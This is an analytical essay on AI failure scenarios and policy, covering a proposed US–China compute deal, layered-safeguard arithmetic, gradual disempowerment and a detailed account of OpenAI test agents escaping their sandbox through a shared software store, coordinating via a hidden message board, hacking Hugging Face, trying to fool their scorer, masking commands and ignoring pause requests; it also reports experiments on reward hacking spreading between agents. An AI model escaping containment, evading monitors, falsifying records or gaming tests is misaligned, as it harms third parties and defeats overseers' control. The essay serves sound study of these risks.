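Whether the deal can be reversed matters because the number of chips keeps growing while it lasts, a build-up that Tom Davidson of Forethought calls "dry tinder". Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, so a hundred times as much would make it about ten times as fast. A race that would have taken a year in 2029 might then take five weeks.

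The proposed answer is mutually assured compute destruction, in which both governments would have switches that could destroy the new data centres if the deal collapsed. A cruder version puts American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them and the owner would rather destroy them than let that happen.

Plan A assumes that the American government makes good choices, while everyone else, including China, is meant to behave realistically. It therefore can't answer Barnett's critics, who doubt that governments would choose so well. Plan A gives its own scenario, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. After an OpenAI model broke out of a test in July 2026, he raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and cut his estimate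 for Plan D from 30 to 20.

Kokotajlo also told Lawfare that he may have left out serious American regulation. Almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China, but he now thinks such regulation would probably come first and make a deal easier to reach.

### Objections to the deal

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared fear isn't enough to make a bargain. China would gain access to American research and time to catch up, which Washington would refuse to give. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspectors can detect cheating, but they can't give either country a reason to stay in a deal that no longer benefits it. Friedman also doubts that a president could reorganise a private industry so fast when Congress, the courts and the states could all interfere.

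A reader of the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues noticed that it left out the possibility that a government that thought superintelligence was near and extremely dangerous might take over the AI companies. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a supplier makes this omission harder to defend, though excluding a company is much less drastic than nationalising it.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn asked in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* why China would want such an intrusive agreement. American models were perhaps eight months ahead, but China led in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and might not believe that being a few months behind could be fatal. Kokotajlo conceded that this would weaken China's reasons for a deal, but added that America would have more reason to want one if China caught up.

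1a3orn's other main objection is that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one scene, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators consider it dangerous and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban. If they failed to agree, either could destroy much of the other's economy. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the evidence of an AI race might come from a panel of experts who disagree. Friedman adds that vulnerable data centres could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm.

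Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thinks transparency and the switches would improve on the present situation even if countries had to muddle through their disputes. He may be right, but presidents would first have to accept a new and very concrete danger. According to figures Friedman takes from the authors' own analysis, the deal has about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

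Transparency also has drawbacks. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes having to question AI companies through a formal questionnaire. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. Full transparency would let outsiders look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about. But companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and America would lose much of its lead, so she expects the world to settle for less.

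1a3orn worries that governments could watch ordinary users too. Kokotajlo says customers' conversations would remain as private as they are now. But as 1a3orn reads the plan, at most 100,000 top-end chips would be guaranteed to run without providers keeping records, while up to 100 billion could run without that guarantee. If companies used their full allowances, about one chip in a million would have it. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with far more protection, and that surveillance would probably be worse if companies kept racing.

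Some critics think Plan A is still too fast. Soares, quoted by thezvi, calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written. He hopes it would produce enough alarming evidence for world leaders to switch to Plan S. Hobbhahn, whose portrayal of a forgetful public had provoked Schubert, first thought that Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right. He then decided that this showed how hard the problem was, and that the plan was a good one.

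## What do near-misses and partial recoveries look like?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and repaired its systems. Alignment failure stories rarely centre on a recovery like this, because a writer who has chosen a catastrophic ending needs every safeguard to fail.

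### What a catastrophe has to get past

Six of the seven best-known stories include a near-miss or a partial recovery, but only *AI 2027* has an ending that depends on one. This is probably largely because, as Kokotajlo complains, most writers choose an ending and arrange the plot to reach it. If the story must end with everyone dead, an engineer who spots the problem halfway through has to be ignored, overruled or too late.

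In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask instead how humanity could survive the next few thousand years, and find four main ways.

| Layer | How humanity survives | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI | Progress has been fast, and developers have plenty of money and talent |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would lead to such AI | Nobody can stop the race alone, and everyone wants the benefits |
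| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying people | AI and people may compete for resources, and people plan to control AI |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | The more powerful the AI, the more reliable the safeguards have to be |

They combine the four in a "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention. Each safeguard is like a slice of cheese with holes in it, and a disaster happens only if the holes in all the slices line up. They calculate the chance of catastrophe by multiplying together each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier layers have failed. If that chance is 50 per cent for every layer, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent. If it is 90 per cent, the result is about 66 per cent, and if it is 10 per cent, the result is one in 10,000.

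With the 50 per cent figures, 15 futures out of 16 contain a safeguard that works, and someone who reads only catastrophe stories sees none of them. But two futures in three end badly with the 90 per cent figures, so the stories are a much fairer sample. Leaving out recoveries therefore misleads readers more if AI is less dangerous, and many readers hope to learn from the stories how dangerous it is.

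Safeguards often fail for the same reason, so a second layer is more likely to fail given that the first has failed. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and each layer fails 10 per cent of the time in the careful world and 90 per cent in the careless one. Each layer then fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × (0.1⁴ + 0.9⁴), or about 33 per cent, which is five times what it would be if the layers were independent. Once the first layer has failed, the world is probably the careless one, so the chance that the second fails rises from 50 to 82 per cent. If the layers always failed together, the chance of catastrophe would be 50 per cent, and the last three layers would add no protection.

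A race between companies could weaken several safeguards at once. A company in a hurry might skimp on both alignment and oversight while lobbying against a ban. But failures can also make later safeguards stronger, for example if an accident frightens governments into a ban.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5 per cent. To keep the total risk to 5 per cent, someone who gives the two plateaus an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity must also give alignment and oversight a 75 per cent chance of saving it if the plateaus fail. All these inputs are guesses. The arithmetic is more useful when applied to a company that relies on several safeguards to contain an AI system, because people can find out afterwards which safeguards failed and why.

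### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well AI can attack software. Each task gives an AI agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off its usual protections against hacking to find out the most its models could do.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection, and wasn't supposed to communicate with the other agents. But they could all install software from an internal store called Artifactory, where the trouble started two months before the attack. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

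| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the software store asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet, and around this time an OpenAI team notices the notes and some of the forbidden access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advise that it need not stop |
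| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the store, and staff find that agents had taken administrator control and rebuild it |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts the tests, and agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the agents, and then to the connection with Hugging Face |
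| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models did it |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. The agents were still active, and by 19 July they had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the crash in early July didn't know that agents had been using the store as a message board, or what this meant. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, which also happened to wipe the board, and let the tests resume.

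OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research who was working for METR. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent accounted for most of the activity. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation attributes roughly 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use in a more restricted form.

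The agents used login credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally made public, along with previously unknown flaws. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on a single machine to administrator-level control over several groups of machines. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

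Outside investigators found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, although both companies had first thought they were trying to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents had obtained the flag, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

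Many of these agents probably had tasks that nobody could solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

### Who stopped it, and what it cost

Hugging Face's defences also relied on AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the alarm was raised by a system that uses a language model to sort through security signals. Staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with freely available weights, which they ran on their own computers. It helped them do in hours what would usually have taken days.

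In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Willison (2026) finds it infuriating that OpenAI's model attacked without restrictions while the victim couldn't get help from commercial models. He thinks the restrictions on commercial models may be making people less safe. Hugging Face, however, says the episode is not an argument against those safety measures, and recommends that defenders have their own model ready before an attack.

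Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. These steps were probably not the only reason the attack ended, because many of the agents' runs finished early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why.

The agents read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, and some records of search queries. They also copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for databases, cloud services and staff messaging. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first announcement that the agents had used four accounts on other services. The recovery was partial because Hugging Face could replace the credentials but couldn't undo the copying of its code.

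OpenAI shut down the internal model and locked away its weights. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and in mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to the incident and partly to the hacking ability of an upcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model over cyber concerns.

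OpenAI's sandboxes are now more isolated, and automated monitors examine what agents do and how they reason during training and tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It may be right, but staff would also have had to act on the alert. When an alert on 27 June led staff to the right test, they let it continue.

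The incident also illustrates correlated failure. OpenAI had one safeguard to keep agents off the internet and another to keep them apart. Both depended on the same software store, so agents that learned to abuse the store got past both. Hugging Face's alarm did not depend on that store, and it worked. OpenAI's report recommends overlapping safeguards that are independent of one another.

### Other near-misses

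After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Meta reported a similar case.

A near-miss can also be much less dramatic than these. Suppose security researchers use AI to find a serious flaw in software that most websites run, and the websites install a fix before attackers can exploit the flaw. Fiction probably under-represents near-misses of this kind partly because it is hard to build a thriller around people installing an update. They are also harder to learn from, since nobody can say how bad the attacks would have been if the fix had come a week later.

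### What the stories got right

In a LessWrong discussion of the independent investigation, a moderator wrote that people had predicted the broad outline of the Hugging Face incident long ago, but that the moderator, who was one of them, had not foreseen the details. The famous stories also mostly anticipated the outline but not the details.

In Gwern's story, an AI escapes from a company's experiment, and managers who receive a warning rerun the analysis when they should shut the machine down. OpenAI's staff also received warnings, in June and July, and they investigated, fixed something and carried on. In Hobbhahn's story, AI systems learn from an earlier system's defeat. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control.

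The closest match is Christiano's 2021 story, in which machines trained to avoid bad reports tamper with the sensors. OpenAI's agents worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions. They developed a way to appear to run one command while running another, which the investigators found in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, always in small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are not obviously consistent, though they may refer to different records.

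The agents' motive was much less grand than those in the stories. Gwern's AI takes over the world, and Christiano's influence-seekers want power. OpenAI's agents broke into a company because they were worried about a marking scheme that they had misunderstood. They were also disorganised. Some ignored requests to pause and got in the way of others' work, and they left behind logs that Hugging Face later used to reconstruct the attack.

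The scale of the cooperation surprised Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, who had expected a few separate escapes, or perhaps one agent with several helpers (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). Instead, hundreds of agents with different tasks divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the group. A commenter on the report found a precedent in *The Terrarium*, a lesser-known LessWrong story in which agents use emotional language to pressure others into sacrificing themselves.

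Little in the famous stories resembles what happened to the defenders. Safety filters stopped Hugging Face from using the best models, so it used a model from China instead. The company responsible was more forthcoming than the companies in most failure stories. It admitted what had happened within two days of its own alert and let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts.

### Does the world need a warning shot?

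OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Researchers have argued for years about whether there would be any warning shots and whether they would help.

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Without such a signal for AGI, Yudkowsky expected people to keep disagreeing about whether it was close until it arrived.

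His essay was about the arrival of powerful AI, but its argument also applies to accidents. An incident becomes a warning shot only if people interpret it as one. In a near-miss, by definition, the worst didn't happen, so anyone who wants to can call it a bug that engineers have now fixed. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Willison counted 81 uses of "marketing" in one online discussion of it and urged readers not to dismiss the attack as a stunt.

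Some people who worry about AI hope for something harder to dismiss, such as a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. A post from August 2026 argues that such a disaster shouldn't be necessary. Concern about AI has grown for more than 15 years without a catastrophe, and very quickly in 2026. Job losses could create support for regulation, and smaller incidents like the one at Hugging Face also attract attention. The post's main argument is that politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting because it wouldn't kill them personally, whereas uncontrolled AI might. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anybody had detonated one.

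The comparison is weaker than it looks, because governments that understood the potential of nuclear weapons mostly responded by building them. A reader of the post also objected that people change their minds because of vivid experiences, not abstract predictions. But the reader added that the experience needn't be real and that stories such as *AI 2027* could provide it. If so, a story without recoveries may frighten people while giving them little idea of what to do.

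In reply to people who hope for a clear warning, Kokotajlo says the failures that matter may stay hidden. Cotra makes a similar argument from the Hugging Face attack. The agents in that attack were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to deceive humans, but the same skills would work on humans. Cotra thinks that by early 2027 the best agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running. Those agents could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, so the Hugging Face attack might be the last clear warning.

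There is some reason to expect more visible failures. AI systems are very good at some things and poor at others, and the rash ones are likely to act before the capable ones are ready. OpenAI's agents could find unknown flaws in well-defended software but were wrong about how OpenAI would mark their test. With thousands of agents running, one careless group can expose the problem. There is much less reason to think that no failures are hidden, because the agents that get caught will tend to be the ones that weren't trying to hide from people.

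Cappelen and colleagues raise the possibility that preventing accidents could make catastrophe more likely. In their example, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since a given accident might do little to bring about a ban and would certainly hurt someone. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to ensure that any accident or near-miss that does occur leads to restrictions.

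The record of 2026 suggests that acting on warnings is difficult even inside one company. None of the warnings that OpenAI's staff had between May and early July led to a lasting halt. State attorneys general later wrote to OpenAI about such "red flags", according to the essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?*. OpenAI made major changes only after the agents had attacked another company, but it made them within weeks, and nobody had died.

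How much others learn from a near-miss depends on who investigates it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited the outside researchers to events up to 13 July, which excluded the later compromise of its own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI to read it, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They also admit that some of their decisions about wording and redactions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. One commenter on LessWrong wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and the law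 to require an investigation of any sufficiently severe AI incident.

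## Do failures short of catastrophe matter?

Most AI failures are much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, and they matter even if they never lead to anything worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In hospitals it swamped doctors with false alarms and missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and a missed case can kill the patient.

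People often merge this point with a much more ambitious claim, that many lesser failures could together cause a catastrophe. Counting the patients the sepsis tool missed could show that it did harm, but anyone arguing that such harms add up would have to explain how each one makes the next worse, and why people wouldn't repair the damage in between. Merging the claims is also risky, because if the main reason given for fixing hospital software is that bad software might help to end civilisation, people who find that far-fetched may stop caring about the patients too.

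### How lesser failures could add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Toby Ord, a prominent writer on existential risk, explicitly defined catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination of bad ones, which excludes accumulative catastrophes.

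Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. By then, convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Hackers break into homes through internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and citizens trust them less. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems threatens humanity's survival by itself.

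Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI trading has already made unstable, and riots follow from the crash. Years of fakes have left people too divided to restore order easily. Errors in AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

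In the decisive version, one superintelligence can reach almost every part of society, and each resource it acquires helps it acquire more. In the accumulative version, many weaker systems each damage some part of society, and the danger grows because society gets worse at repairing itself.

A made-up example shows why repair matters. Suppose a society has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a shock that it can't recover from. Over 50 years, its chance of collapse is about 5 per cent. If unrepaired damage doubles the yearly chance every ten years, the total rises to about 27 per cent, though nobody could identify a single failure as the cause. If people repair the damage as fast as it appears, the total stays at about 5 per cent.

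Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. Her example is Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because connections also carry vaccines and money to the places that need them.

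The 2040 story also relies on a blackout across three continents, which would be a disaster in any society. In theory, a modest disturbance is enough once society has become fragile. Kasirzadeh's argument makes an accumulative catastrophe believable, but she doesn't estimate where the critical thresholds lie or show how likely such a catastrophe is.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow catastrophe in which life might improve for years. The paper starts from two reasons why institutions serve people: people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, and institutions need people, which is easier to overlook. This need gives governments a selfish reason to look after citizens, as 80,000 Hours also describes. Companies likewise need workers and customers, and about 60 per cent of American national income has gone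 to labour for over a century.

AI could remove the second reason by doing the work, generating the tax revenue and staffing the army. Kulveit and colleagues compare states in that position to states funded by oil, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

Nobody has to plan this, because competition pushes companies and countries to automate, as in Critch's production web. Each AI system can do what its owner asks while humanity as a whole loses influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent this.

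Attempts to fix one institution can make people more dependent on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can still buy things, but they lose power over the government because it no longer needs their taxes. They also come to depend on its payments, which gives it power over them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Crime may fall and public services may improve along the way, whereas society visibly deteriorates in Kasirzadeh's story. Because of these improvements, people would have little reason to object until their objections no longer had any effect.

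The weakest step in the argument is the claim that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Laws, habits and officials' consciences might keep a government decent even when it has no selfish reason to be. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its courts and army, so it is only a partial test of the claim. The argument also requires AI to replace people in nearly all important work, because workers who remain essential can still strike.

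### Where published scenarios cluster

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed what experts mean by losing control of AI. The team searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for passages explaining in detail how AI could bring about some outcome. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including those in the EU's code of practice and the International AI Safety Report. Only 12 of the scenarios described the outcome concretely enough for the team to estimate its cost.

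The team compared these 12 on two measures. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more harm and to halt the harm it has already started. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

They then distinguish three degrees. A deviation does a little harm and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The boundary between the first two is about $1.4 billion in damage, the American government's threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation.

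Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, including two pandemics, two critical infrastructure failures and a war. The other four, including *AI 2027*, end in extinction, and none of the 12 is a deviation.

Stix and colleagues use a single estimate of economic cost for both measures. The score is 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion), so $1 scores 0, $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase adds about 7 points. The table applies this formula to three cases. The team estimated the costs of the blackouts and of extinction, while the cost of the eggs is what the customer paid.

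| Case | Cost | Score on both measures | Severity | Persistence | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent buys a dozen eggs after a user asks it only to find the cheapest | $31 | 10 | One customer overpays | The customer can stop the agent at once | Deviation |
| AI systems that manage power grids cause blackouts in America and Europe | $2.26 trillion | 84 | 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand goes unmet for three months | Some of the systems lock people out | Bounded |
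| AI kills everyone in the "race" ending of *AI 2027* | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Everyone dies | Nobody is left to stop it | Strict |

The logarithm lets all three fit on one graph, but a reader could think extinction is ten times as bad as overpriced eggs, when it costs about 18 trillion times as much.

A more serious problem is that every case gets the same score for persistence as for severity. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the two can differ, but think they are close enough in these 12 scenarios. One scenario, from *TASRA*, is about an email assistant that makes people distrust each other. The team assumed it would give an extra 1 per cent of American adults an anxiety disorder, at a medical cost of $6.32 billion a year, which scores 66. In the story, it takes years for everyone to notice the pattern, so the assistant should probably score higher for persistence than for severity.

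Accumulative risk is about failures that do little harm each day but are almost impossible to stop, and the graph has no place for them. The team also excluded human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method. Their review is therefore poor evidence about whether writers neglect slow harms.

Stix and colleagues infer from the absence of small cases that experts don't usually mean small failures when they talk about losing control. They add that calling every mishap a loss of control could make people sceptical of the real thing. That seems right about the term, but it doesn't follow that writers think small failures are unimportant. Few people would write a detailed scenario about something as minor as a grocery order. The review also classifies each scenario only by its final outcome, so it records *AI 2027* as extinction and leaves out the lesser failures that come first.

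### Cheating that spreads between agents

A small failure can spread widely without doing much harm. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating passes from one AI agent to another. They involved 20,111 agents and six commercial models, though one OpenAI model accounted for about 80 per cent of the agents.

Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test that required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the problem. A cheating agent wrote a program that gave the wrong answer in order to pass.

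Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, each labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the rejected cheats in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent helped more if it came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82 per cent if it was already marked as accepted.

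Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheat in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds where the honest agents stayed silent, but warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12 per cent. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

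The habit didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In a different experiment, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those who hadn't seen one. The difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Models also varied, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

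Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so cheating rates could be quite different in ordinary office work. The results still support part of Kasirzadeh's account, that failures can travel through the connections between systems. They also suggest that a company could test every agent separately, find little cheating, and still be surprised by how they behave as a team.

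But failures can spread without accumulating. A hundred faulty programs may do a hundred times as much harm as one without making the next hundred any harder to fix. To support the accumulative hypothesis, a study would have to show that the cheating made people less able to notice it or fix the resulting faults, for example because agents had also corrupted the tests that engineers rely on.

### Ordinary failures as the main story

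Narayanan and Kapoor think lesser failures deserve most of the attention, though they doubt these will add up to an existential catastrophe. They regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. Such technologies change the world, but over decades. Inventors have to turn a new method into products, and then organisations have to rearrange their work around those products. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show up clearly in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their factories first.

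Similarly, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They are more worried about people and companies using AI to pursue their own interests, which could lead to job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and a weaker free press.

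American employment figures have so far fitted the prediction of slow change. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan report that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, agrees with them about jobs. Unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable. These figures are also a reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment has got far, though they are weak evidence about what much stronger AI would do.

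The argument from slow adoption doesn't cover every danger. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the same essay that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change how they work. An AI system that escapes can too, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face within days.

That incident also casts some doubt on the story of the paperclip robot. OpenAI let its tests resume after earlier warnings, so companies evidently don't always redesign a system when it misbehaves in a test. But Hugging Face's own defences stopped the attack, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the main protection should come from the places an AI might attack rather than from the AI's good behaviour.

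### The case for writing about extinction

People usually make technology safer by learning from accidents. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading. Nobody can learn from extinction afterward, so people have to think it through beforehand, and stories are one of the few ways to do that. Researchers depend less on fiction to study faulty medical software and cheating agents because records of these failures already exist.

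The table also understates how bad extinction would be. Its figure of $543.5 trillion averages two estimates, one that values each life at $50,000 and one that adds up the world's wealth. Neither counts anyone who would have been born later. Even without those people, a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that such percentages have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They compare misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question, but nobody has a comparable way to settle the one about AI. The comparison also supports their opponents, since the astronomers took the 2 per cent seriously enough to keep measuring.

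Another argument for the genre's focus on catastrophe is that attention is limited and people are already working on lesser harms. Customers can sue over a faulty product, and American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024. A writer with time for one story might reasonably choose catastrophe because it has no victims yet to complain about it.

This works better for some lesser harms than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, the harm is fairly easy to trace to the manufacturer, whose reputation suffers immediately. The harms of social media are so hard to trace that researchers still disagree about them, and regulators have been slow to act. A writer can probably leave the sepsis tool to doctors and lawyers, but if an email assistant makes millions of people slightly more anxious, there may be nobody looking for the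 harm. Whether stories about extinction take attention away from such harms is a separate question.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could permanently lose control of their future without any decisive event. Someone who cares most about permanent losses, such as extinction, should then want stories about this as well as about sudden takeovers. Christiano's *What failure looks like* and Critch's production web are early examples of such stories. Not every small failure is urgent, even on the accumulative view. The most worrying are those that make other failures harder to notice or repair, such as the collapse of trust in Kasirzadeh's story.

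Governments can't always guard against both kinds of danger at once. Kasirzadeh recommends central control over the most advanced AI and many separate bodies to watch for smaller harms building up. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that limiting powerful AI to a few organisations might help contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power and expose everyone to the same weaknesses. They recommend starting with measures that help in either case, such as requiring companies to report harmful incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

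## What did the stories say about the inner lives of AI systems?

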